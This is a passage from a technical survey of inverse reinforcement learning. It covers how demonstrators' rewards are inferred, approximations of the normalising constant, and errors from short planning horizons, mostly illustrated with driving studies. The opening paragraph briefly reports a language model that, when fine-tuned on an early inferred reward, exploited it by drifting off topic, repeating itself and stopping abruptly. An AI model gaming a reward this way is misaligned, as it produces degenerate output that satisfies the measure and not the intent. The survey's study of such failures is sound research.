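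In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) come closest to the original problem, because they try to infer what a language model was trained to do. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and paired the trained models' answers with answers from the same models before this training. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and a mean-field Gaussian approximates the posterior over the weights. Each answer counts as one decision, so no planning is needed and the ELBO is easy to compute, even for a model with eight billion parameters.

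The predictions of which answer came from the trained model were well calibrated. Bou and colleagues also added the data in five rounds, using each posterior as the next prior, and present the steady narrowing of the posterior as evidence that the reward was becoming less ambiguous. But with this model the narrowing is guaranteed whatever the data are, because at the optimum each weight's new precision (1 divided by its variance) equals the old precision plus a term that can't be negative. The mean-field family also ignores correlations between weights, and much of the ambiguity may lie in those correlations.

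A similar objection applies to the finding that uncertainty about an answer's reward correlates almost perfectly (0.989) with how unusual the answer is. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its variance is itself a kind of squared distance from the average training example.

As a final test, they fine-tuned the original model on the inferred reward to see whether it would become less toxic. The test failed with the posterior mean from the first round, because the model learned to exploit the reward by drifting off topic, repeating itself and stopping abruptly. With the means from later rounds, the model stayed fluent, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

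## Approximating the normalising constant over trajectories

The trajectory model common in continuous control is called the maximum-entropy model. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed it in 2008. A trajectory τ with total reward R_θ(τ) has probability

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\int e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

Z(θ) is the normalising constant. The model's name comes from another derivation, which considers all distributions over trajectories whose average features, such as speed and distance to other cars, match those of the demonstrations. The one with the highest entropy assumes the least beyond those averages, and it has this exponential form. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the model this way, and new methods such as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still build on the model.

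The model describes the entropy-regularised demonstrator from the discussion of identifiability when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, weighting trajectories by exp(reward) makes lucky outcomes more probable than they really are, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is optimistic. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard remedy, causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices. The methods below mostly assume deterministic transitions, for which the original model and the causal-entropy version agree.

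### Why the constant matters

Suppose a driver can either stay behind a slow lorry, for a total reward of 0, or overtake it, for a total reward of θ. Then Z(θ) = 1 + e^θ, and at θ = 3 the driver overtakes with probability 0.95.

Maximum likelihood looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. If the total reward is a weighted sum of features, R_θ(τ) = θ·f(τ), the log likelihood of a demonstration ξ is θ·f(ξ) − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the average of f(τ) over the model's own trajectories, so the gradient is

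$$\nabla_\theta\log P(\xi\mid\theta)=f(\xi)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid\theta)}[f(\tau)]$$

This gradient is the difference between observed and expected features, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses to fit its weights. In the lorry example, the only feature is whether the driver overtakes. If the driver stays behind and the current estimate is θ = 3, the gradient is 0 − 0.95, so the estimate should fall. For a driver who overtakes 30 times out of 100, the gradient reaches zero at θ = −0.85, where the model also predicts overtaking 30% of the time.

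Markov chain sampling over θ needs the same constant, because the ratio that decides whether to move from θ to θ′ is now

$$\frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)}\cdot e^{R_{\theta'}(\xi)-R_\theta(\xi)}\cdot\frac{Z(\theta)}{Z(\theta')}$$

After the driver has stayed behind once, a proposed move from θ = 3 to θ = 0 under a flat prior has a ratio of 21.1/2 = 10.5. The reward for staying behind is 0 under both values of θ, so without the normalising constants the ratio would be 1.

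*Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and its Application for Mental Simulation* (Huang, Farahmand and colleagues, 2015) combines approximate dynamic programming with random sampling for problems too large for exact dynamic programming, and proves an upper bound on the resulting error. Most later methods for continuous problems avoid dynamic programming over the whole state space.

### The Laplace approximation

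Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the integral over all trajectories with one that has a closed form. Their method, CIOC, assumes deterministic transitions, so the starting state and the controls determine the whole trajectory. Write u for the demonstrated controls, a list of d numbers with every steering and acceleration value at every time step. The derivation has three steps:

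1. Approximate the total reward of any other controls ũ by a second-order expansion around the demonstration, where g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the controls and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$R(\tilde u)\approx R(u)+(\tilde u-u)^{\mathsf T}g+\tfrac12(\tilde u-u)^{\mathsf T}H(\tilde u-u)$$

2. Integrate the exponential of this expression. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the exponential is a Gaussian bump, and the normalising constant is approximately

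$$Z\approx e^{R(u)}\,e^{-\frac12 g^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g}\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|-H|^{-1/2}$$

3. Divide exp(R(u)) by this constant and take the logarithm:

$$\log P(u\mid\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,g^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

The total reward R(u) cancels, leaving only its slope and curvature at the demonstration. The first term is zero at a peak of the reward and negative elsewhere, and the second is larger for steeper peaks. CIOC therefore favours rewards that put the demonstration close to the top of a steep peak.

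These two terms can conflict. Suppose the only control is the steering angle u, and the reward is −(k/2)(u − m)², where m is the best angle and the steepness k is unknown. If the demonstrated angle is 0.5 away from m, the log likelihood is −1.04 for k = 1, −0.73 for k = 4 and −1.53 for k = 16. It is lower at k = 1 than at k = 4 because a flat peak spreads probability over angles much further from m, and lower at k = 16 because a very steep peak makes a miss of 0.5 unlikely. The formula is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

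CIOC requires only local optimality. Small changes to the controls should lower the reward, but a completely different trajectory may score better. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a roundabout route.

The approximation also takes little compute. Its main step is solving a linear system, and the work grows with the cube of d, so a demonstration twice as long takes about eight times as much work. Linearising the car's dynamics around the demonstration makes the work proportional to the demonstration's length. The method doesn't use a grid of states, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of cars.

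The method requires differentiable features, which makes a sudden penalty for a collision awkward to include. The reward must also curve downwards at every demonstration, or the logarithm may be undefined. To find a valid starting point, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves downwards everywhere, then reduce its weight to zero during the optimisation.

### Levine and Koltun's experiments

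In a navigation task on a plane, the true reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. Levine and Koltun gave several methods either globally or locally optimal demonstrations, and tested the inferred rewards by planning globally optimal paths with them. With locally optimal demonstrations, CIOC converged to the correct behaviour, while a maximum-entropy method on a grid of states did not, however many demonstrations it received. In a robot arm task, the grid method became intractable with more than two joints, while adding joints had little effect on the quality of CIOC's rewards.

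They also tested CIOC in a driving simulator in which people controlled the gas, brakes and steering. The people drove aggressively and cut in front of other cars, drove fast but kept their distance, or followed other cars closely. CIOC learned from sixteen 13-second demonstrations. Levine and Koltun then planned paths with each learned reward and compared them with human driving that they had held back:

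| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Seconds close behind another car | Seconds close in front of another car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | CIOC | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | CIOC | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | CIOC | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned driving, but it differs from the human driving in some details. The evasive reward led to 60% more time close behind other cars, and the tailgater reward led to 15% slower driving. The comparison can't show whether CIOC inferred the drivers' rewards correctly, because nobody knows their true rewards and rewards with quite different weights could produce similar averages.

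### A manoeuvre the formula leaves out

Suppose the driver in the lorry example also has to steer. Staying behind and overtaking are now separate peaks in the total reward, with the same shape, but the overtaking peak is higher by 3. Since e³ is about 20, the true normalising constant is about 21 times the contribution from staying behind, and a driver stays behind with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. If the demonstrator stays behind, CIOC's integral covers only that peak, so the approximation gives staying behind a probability of 1.

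An error of this kind would be harmless if it were the same for every candidate reward, but it depends on θ. Let the overtaking peak be higher by θ, which is −3, 0 or 3 with equal prior probability, and let θ have no effect on the shape of either peak. The driver stays behind:

| θ | Chance of staying behind | Exact posterior | CIOC's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
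| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

CIOC's posterior equals the prior because the slope and curvature at the demonstration are the same for all three values of θ, so the local formula provides no evidence about θ. Averaged over both manoeuvres, exact inference lowers the expected log loss from 1.10 to 0.76, so the approximation gap is 0.33.

The local formula can even favour the wrong reward. Suppose instead that θ multiplies the whole reward, so that θ = 2 doubles the steepness of both peaks and the difference between them, from 3 to 6. The driver stays behind and steers exactly at the peak for staying behind. With a single control, the CIOC likelihood is 1.4 times as high for θ = 2 as for θ = 1, because the steering was perfect. The exact likelihood is about 14 times as high for θ = 1 as for θ = 2, because a driver with θ = 2 would hardly ever have stayed behind.

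CIOC therefore cannot use the information in the driver's choice of manoeuvre, which is a serious limitation for studying biased demonstrators. If myopic drivers reveal their preferences through that choice, as the myopic demonstrator in the grid did by choosing the near goal, CIOC will have a larger gap for them than for drivers who reveal their preferences through fine steering.

Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method doesn't use global optimality when it is present, though this can be an advantage. If the driver stays behind the lorry out of habit and never considers overtaking, the exact maximum-entropy posterior will wrongly indicate that the driver dislikes overtaking. CIOC avoids this error because its posterior doesn't indicate whether the driver likes overtaking. But a model of a driver who compares all the manoeuvres needs a normalising constant that covers them all.

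### Sampling trajectories with Langevin dynamics

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, keep the full reward function and estimate the expected features in the gradient from simulated trajectories. They generate these with Langevin dynamics, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that repeatedly moves the controls uphill and adds random noise z:

$$u_{s+1}=u_s+\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\,\nabla_u R_\theta(u_s)+\delta z_s$$

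The constant Z(θ) doesn't depend on u, so it vanishes from the gradient with respect to u and isn't needed here. After 64 steps of size δ, the method treats the result as a sample from the model. It then changes θ in proportion to the difference between the demonstrated and sampled features, and starts again.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real driving data, one from repeated trips along a stretch of highway in Massachusetts and the other from NGSIM, a public collection of traffic recordings from US Highway 101. They measured the distance in metres between the predicted and real positions. Their baselines included CIOC and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

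| Method | Massachusetts, error after 3 s | NGSIM, error after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 4.92 |
| CIOC | 0.99 | 4.53 |
| GAIL | 0.98 | 2.36 |
| Optimised trajectories (iLQR, a standard control algorithm) | 0.79 | 1.87 |
| Optimised trajectories (gradient descent) | 0.66 | 2.14 |
| Langevin samples | 0.64 | 1.86 |

CIOC was barely better than assuming that the car keeps its speed and direction, and in Massachusetts it was worse over the first second. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the Laplace approximation being too inaccurate for such complex costs. This is plausible, but the approximation's failure to consider other manoeuvres may not be the main reason. Two variants of their own method also ignore other manoeuvres, because they drop the random noise and compare the demonstration with a single optimised trajectory, yet on each dataset one of them nearly matched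 Langevin sampling. CIOC's need for smooth features may have contributed to the errors, since one feature was the distance to the nearest obstacle, which changes abruptly when a different obstacle becomes the nearest.

Langevin sampling can also miss a manoeuvre. All 64 steps are short, so a walk that starts near a trajectory that stays behind the lorry will probably end near one too, even if overtaking is 20 times as likely. The sampled features will then resemble those of a driver who always stays behind, and the gradient will contain little evidence about the missed manoeuvre. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) warns that Markov chain methods can take arbitrarily long to produce diverse samples from a distribution with several separate peaks.

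Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to propose the initial trajectories, and 8 Langevin steps then gave the same error as 32 steps without the network. Langevin training with a linear cost took about two hours on the Massachusetts data, compared with 40 minutes for CIOC. Both methods give a point estimate of θ.

### Importance sampling with a learned policy

Another approach estimates the constant itself. If a known distribution q generates trajectories, then

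$$Z(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for q generating some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every trajectory a nonzero probability, but a poor choice of q makes individual estimates useless. In the lorry example at θ = 3, Z is 21.1. Suppose q generates the overtaking trajectory only once in 1,000 samples. A batch of 100 samples then contains no overtaking 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of about 1. If exactly one sample contains overtaking, the estimate is about 200.

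The ideal q is proportional to exp(reward), which is the unknown distribution itself. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) introduced a method that approaches this ideal gradually by alternating between two steps. It updates the reward using the current samples, then trains the policy that generates the samples to get more of the updated reward while staying as random as possible. The method also adds the demonstrations to the pool of samples, so q always covers the demonstrated behaviour.

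Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with people guiding the arm by hand to provide 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. The robot placed a plate in a rack on every attempt, but never did so with an earlier method that used a fixed q. In a second task, it poured almonds from one cup into another, and 85% landed in the target cup, compared with 10% for the earlier method.

These results came from the policy the robot learned along with the reward. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the finished pouring reward, only 34% of the almonds landed in the cup. They explain that in complex tasks the learned rewards tend to account for the demonstrations "only locally", and suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. This is fine if the goal is to teach a robot to pour, but finding out what the demonstrator wants requires the reward itself.

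They also tested the method without dividing by q(τ), a step some earlier researchers had recommended leaving out. In a simple problem with known trajectory distributions, this version still recovered the average trajectory but substantially overestimated the variation around it. An inferred reward with this error would make the demonstrator look more careless than they are.

### Adversarial methods

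A classifier can estimate the constant too. Finn, Christiano and colleagues consider a classifier that receives a trajectory and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator and not from the policy q. They build the reward into the classifier:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}$$

If equal numbers of trajectories come from each source and the best possible classifier gives a trajectory a probability of 0.8 of coming from the demonstrator, the demonstrator produces it four times as often as the policy does. Since q(τ) is known, this determines the reward up to the constant log Z, and Z is learned as an additional parameter. Finn and colleagues prove that the best value of Z is an importance-sampling estimate of the normalising constant, and that this procedure is mathematically equivalent to guided cost learning.

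Despite this equivalence, the method was impractical. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reports tests on simulated robots, which found that a classifier of whole trajectories overfits easily. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the method scored 461, compared with 1,538 for the demonstrator and 1,239 for the paper's own method, AIRL, which classifies single state-action pairs.

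If the reward function is unrestricted, the best AIRL classifier recovers the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This is a valid reward in the original environment, but it only describes the demonstrator's behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the reward to depend on the state alone and use a separate term to account for potential shaping. This version can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward also depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and a further condition on how the states are connected holds.

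To test whether the reward transfers, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of Ant's legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, while one trained on the true reward scored 316. A policy copied from the original robot with GAIL scored −59. So the learned reward was useful on a different body, but much less so than the true one. Restricting the reward to states also wouldn't work for a driver who cares about smooth steering, because that preference concerns actions.

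Adversarial methods remain in use despite their difficulties. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) identifies the nested training of reward and policy as a source of instability and heavy computation, especially in large continuous problems. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still presents AIRL as a standard method but notes that it may require a lot of computation. *rePIRL* (2026) applies the idea to language models, learning a reward for reasoning steps from expert examples. Summing over every possible piece of reasoning is impossible, so the method trains a policy together with the reward and estimates the constant from the policy's samples, as guided cost learning does.

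All of these methods return a single reward function. In principle, importance sampling could also estimate the ratio Z(θ)/Z(θ′) needed for a Markov chain over θ, by reweighting one set of trajectories for each proposed reward. The estimates would be good only for rewards under which the sampled trajectories are still typical. For example, trajectories from a policy that never overtakes provide little information about how probable overtaking would be if the driver valued speed more.

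### A short list of candidate trajectories

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the integral with a sum over about 30 trajectories. They assume that a driver imagines a few plans for the next five seconds, predicts how each would turn out, and picks one with probability proportional to exp(reward). Each candidate trajectory is a smooth polynomial curve from the current state to one of 11 target speeds and one of up to three lateral targets (staying in lane, moving left or moving right).

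This handles the lorry example well, because both staying behind and overtaking are on the list. It also makes the constant quick to recompute. The method simulates each candidate once and stores its features, so Z(θ) is then a sum of about 30 terms for any θ. Fitting one driver's weights from 35 demonstrations took about 18 minutes, most of it spent on the simulations.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 100 drivers from the NGSIM recordings. They measured error as the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the three most probable candidates. The average error on held-out driving was 2.07 metres with separate weights for each driver and 2.68 metres with shared weights. Standard models of car-following and lane-changing had an error of 4.50 metres, but some of the difference comes from the scoring, because these models produced only one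 trajectory each while the reward-based method was scored on the best of three.

In the main version, the simulated cars behind the driver brake if the driver cuts in front of them. In another version, they follow their recorded paths regardless, so some lane changes end in a simulated crash. These lane changes get such a low reward that they add almost nothing to the sum.

| Version | Log likelihood in training | Training error (m) | Test error (m) |
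|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, other cars react | −2.06 | 1.57 | 2.07 |
| Separate weights, other cars don't react | −2.02 | 1.53 | 2.15 |
| Shared weights, other cars react | −2.41 | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| Shared weights, other cars don't react | −2.38 | 2.16 | 3.17 |

Removing alternative trajectories improved the fit to the training data but worsened the predictions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a biased estimate of the normalising constant caused this. An option that the driver could have taken but didn't is evidence about the reward, and the simulation loses that evidence if it excludes the option. Leaving out competing trajectories automatically raises the likelihood, so a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a better approximation.

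### How the candidates change the inferred reward

Adding candidates can be as harmful as removing them. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the unknown θ is the extra reward for passing on the left. A person chooses the left half of the time. If the candidate list has one path on each side, the maximum-likelihood estimate is θ = 0. If it has one path on the left and three nearly identical ones on the right, the model's probability of going left is e^θ/(e^θ + 3), and the estimate rises to log 3, or about 1.10, which implies a preference for the left even though the person's behaviour is the same.

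Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people's choices depend on the number of similar options. One group saw a single good path on each side of an obstacle and chose the left one 47.5% of the time. A second group saw two extra paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The standard model predicts that the extra paths would lower the share choosing left to 23%, but 41% chose left. The second group had only 37 people, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, just small enough to exclude the standard prediction.

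Their alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by the density of trajectories with similar features:

$$p(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\phi(\xi),\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}$$

Here φ(ξ) is the trajectory's features, and s measures how similar another trajectory's features are to these. LESS counts three identical paths as one, so it predicted 47.5% for the second group. The observed figure lies between the two predictions but is closer to that of LESS.

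The standard model learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions of the feature space, where many similar trajectories share the probability, and too much from demonstrations in sparse regions. Adding candidates won't solve this. Even the exact integral gives more probability to a wide gap between obstacles than to a narrow one, because more trajectories fit through it. Whether that is an error depends on how people choose. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each model inferred the reward better when the simulated person had chosen according to that model.

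The researchers also measured how much the posterior depends on which candidate trajectories are used. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug through tasks such as moving around a laptop, and the researchers repeated the inference with ten different random sets of trajectories. In the laptop task, the standard model's posteriors varied significantly more than those of LESS with sets of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the standard model was instead more consistent. They attribute this to the few demonstrations in sparse regions, which dominate the standard posterior whichever candidates it uses. A posterior can therefore be consistent because it gives a few demonstrations too much weight, and the researchers could not check its accuracy because the human demonstrators'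 true reward was unknown.

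## Using an approximate planner inside reward inference

The approximations described so far simplify the posterior or the normalising constant. Another option is to reduce the computation needed for planning by simplifying the planner, for example by limiting it to a few steps of lookahead or by training a neural network to imitate it.

Reward inference searches for rewards that would make a planner produce the observed behaviour, so if the planner makes mistakes, the inferred reward has to compensate for them. Computing choice probabilities with a faulty planner amounts to assuming that the demonstrator has the same faults. This is a form of misspecification, and neither a better sampler nor more demonstrations can correct it.

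### A short horizon exaggerates nearby rewards

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a slow car. Changing lanes gives a reward of −3, and the driver then gains θ at every step from going faster. The road is 15 steps long, the driver plans to the end, and θ is 0.4. Changing lanes is worth 15 × 0.4 − 3 = 3 more than staying, so a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 does it 95% of the time.

The observer knows the penalty for changing lanes but not θ, and saves computation by using a planner that looks five steps ahead. With the true θ, this planner gives a lane change a value of 5 × 0.4 − 3 = −1 and a probability of only 27%. To match the observed 95%, the observer needs 5θ − 3 = 3, which gives θ = 1.2, three times the true value. More data makes the observer more confident in this wrong value. If 0.4 and 1.2 are the only candidates and the driver changes lanes in 19 of 20 decisions, the data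 favour 0.4 by about 60,000 to one under the correct planner, but favour 1.2 by nearly two billion to one under the five-step planner.

The harm depends on where the exaggerated reward is used and on which planner uses it. The table shows how much better it is to change lanes than to stay:

| Situation | True value (θ = 0.4) | Five-step planner, θ = 1.2 | Full planner, θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
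| Same road | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Tight gap, so changing lanes costs 10 | −4 | −4 | 8 |
| Driver must exit after 4 steps | −1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

On roads where the gain lasts 15 steps, the two errors cancel and the five-step planner behaves correctly. If an engineer later gives the inferred reward to a better planner, the car forces its way into tight gaps. If the exit is close, both planners change lanes when the driver would not.

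A one-step planner would need θ = 6, which puts the whole gain into a single step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) deliberately uses this effect by fitting a one-step planner to a controller that plans N steps ahead. The fitted function approximates the controller's Q-function, which adds the cost of the present step to the lowest achievable cost of the remaining ones. This is fine for copying the controller, but the Q-function mixes what the controller is meant to achieve with how the environment behaves. With limits on the states and controls, the Q-function may also consist of a number of quadratic pieces that grows exponentially with N, so a simple formula may not fit it.

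### The best cost for a short-horizon planner

Robots commonly plan with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. Designers usually give the planner the true cost of the task (a cost is a negative reward), sometimes with an extra term for the last planned state. In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked whether giving the planner a different cost would produce better driving, as judged by the true cost.

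They used a driving simulator in which the true cost is a weighted sum of features such as collisions, leaving the road, position relative to the lanes and deviation from a target speed. The planner looked 5 steps ahead, but the task lasted 15 or 20 steps. To find better weights, they ran the planner for the whole task with each candidate set of weights and added up the true cost of the resulting drive. An evolutionary search algorithm used these scores to propose new ones, and stopped after 85 candidates.

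| Scenario | Main weakness of the planner | Reduction in true cost | How the best weights differed from the true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | Short horizon | 86% | Penalised staying in the centre of the lane |
| Merging right with a car in the way | Finds only nearby solutions | 24% | Lower penalty for collisions, higher penalty for being far from the right lane |
| Slow car ahead, about to pick a lane | Ignores that it will replan | 49% | Lower penalty for driving on the lane line, higher penalty for missing the target speed |

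In the first scenario, five steps were too few for the gain in speed to outweigh the cost of crossing the lane line, as in the worked example. Adding a learned estimate of the costs beyond the horizon reduced the true cost by 60%, and combining this estimate with redesigned weights reduced it by 80%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two remedies complement each other, although the redesigned weights alone reduced the true cost by 86%. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated walking robot. When training adjusted the cost to match long-run results, the weights on the last planned state grew significantly, which compensated for the short horizon.

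Jain and colleagues designed costs and did not infer them from demonstrations, but their results suggest that inference with a short-horizon planner could recover the wrong weights. Suppose an observer watches someone drive well over all 15 steps and interprets the driving using a five-step planner. The inference will favour weights that make this planner drive the same way, and these are probably closer to the redesigned weights than to the driver's own. In the merging scenario, the observer might conclude that the driver minds collisions less than they do. The size of the error is unclear, because the search minimised the true cost instead of maximising the probability of a demonstration, and quite different weights may lead to the same driving.

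They also point out that the planner always drives perfectly if its cost is the squared distance between its controls and the best possible ones, at least if its optimisation converges. Like the unrestricted reward in AIRL, this cost merely describes the behaviour.

A short-horizon planner is the right model for a demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead, such as the myopic drivers that Chan and colleagues simulated in a merging task. The distortion arises when the demonstrator's horizon differs from the observer's.

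Redesigned weights can work from starting states that weren't used to find them. Jain and colleagues tested them on 24 new starting positions and speeds in each scenario, keeping the scenarios themselves the same. For the first two scenarios, a search based on a single starting state was enough to improve the driving. The third needed at least five, and with fewer the new weights often did worse than the true ones.

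Racing is a harder test because the road ahead keeps changing. *ZipMPC* (Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) trained a five-step planner to imitate a 25-step planner on a simulated track. Both planners started with the same hand-tuned weights. One version added a constant correction to the short planner's weights, and another used a neural network to adjust them to the curves ahead.

| Planner | Error in imitating the 25-step planner | Lap time (s) |
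|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, original weights | 0.203 | 9.10 |
| 5 steps, constant correction | 0.150 | 8.96 |
| 5 steps, weights adjusted to the curves ahead | 0.068 | 8.39 |
| 25 steps, original weights | 0 | 8.29 |

The constant correction removed only about a quarter of the error, though it did much better when the target was an 18-step planner. The network's weight on lateral position was positive before right-hand curves and negative before left-hand ones. The long-horizon planner's weights were fixed, so an observer who read the learned weights as preferences would wrongly conclude that the driver's preferences changed with the direction of the curve. Most inference methods look for a reward with fixed weights, which could not express this compensation, so the inference could only find an average over the track.

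### Choosing the horizon

The observer usually has to guess how far ahead a demonstrator plans. The discount factor γ limits this horizon much as a fixed number of steps would, since rewards much further away than 1/(1 − γ) steps count for little. This effective horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9.

In the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor is harmful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for every demonstrator model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes Boltzmann-rationality. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and this has no effect on behaviour only if γ is the demonstrator's own discount factor. If the true value is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, a term of 0.01Φ(s′) is left over. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this term can outweigh the rest of the reward.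 A prior that makes huge rewards improbable would limit the damage.

Several demonstrators with different horizons can help, but the result of Cao and colleagues requires the observer to know each discount factor. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors. They show that if the observer assumes the wrong factors, either no reward reproduces all the experts' policies or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that one may not be the true reward. When no reward fits, the observer can tell that the assumed factors are wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the observer could often recover both the factors and the reward.

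Their algorithms search over combinations of the experts' discount factors and fit the best reward for each one. The number of combinations in a grid search would grow exponentially with the number of experts, so they use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination based on the results so far. The method depends on the experts having the same reward. If one doctor takes patients off ventilators earlier than another because of a different view of the risks, the method would attribute this to impatience.

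With little data, a horizon shorter than the demonstrator's may even be preferable. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much reward a learner loses by following the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward and the assumed discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on this loss can be written as

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\;+\;h_0-h$$

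Here h is the assumed effective horizon, h₀ the true one, N the number of observed choices, |S| the number of states, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal under the assumed discount factor. The bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. The square-root term represents error from limited data. It grows with h because a longer horizon allows more policies, which makes overfitting easier. The remaining term, h₀ − h, represents error from planning over too short a horizon, and the best h balances the two errors.

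The bound is far too loose for choosing a horizon. For 100 states, 100 observed choices, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it is lowest at a horizon of about 1.3 steps, even if |Π| is only 1. There it guarantees only that the loss is at most 99.4, when the largest possible loss is 100. The proof also seems to have a gap. It allows a single observation to change the estimation error by its full range, but then uses a rate of convergence that would require each observation to change it by at most 1/N of that range.

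The experiments are better evidence. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu applied two standard inference methods to four kinds of grid environment with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. In all four, a discount factor below 0.99 gave fewer errors, whatever the amount of data. To find it without knowing the expert's policy, they tried 20 values, inferred a reward from 80% of the data for each, and kept the value that best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing the value with the expert's policy fully known.

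But the learned policy used the same shortened horizon as the inference, so the errors from shortening it may have cancelled out. In the lane-changing example, a horizon of 5 with θ = 1.2 predicts held-out choices on the same road exactly as well as a horizon of 15 with θ = 0.4. Cross-validation can't distinguish the two without data from roads of other lengths. Choosing the horizon by cross-validation is therefore sensible for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't show that the reward is right.

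People may not have a single horizon at all. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, extend AIRL by training several policies on one shared reward, each of which adds up the reward over a different number of steps. A separate network then decides how much weight each policy gets in each situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, and measured how often the model's most probable action was the one the person took:

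| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth varies between episodes | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth varies between situations | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning (no reward) | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Varying the depth improved action predictions in both tasks, though copying the actions predicted them better still. The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Across situations, their correlation with standard AIRL's rewards was 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, compared with 0.80 and 0.87 between separate training runs of the new method. One reason may be that even the shallow policies each have a learned estimate of the value beyond their depth. If these estimates were perfect, the depth wouldn't matter. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also mention earlier work on road networks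 in which planning ten steps at a time predicted routes at least as well as an infinite horizon.

### Learning the planner from data

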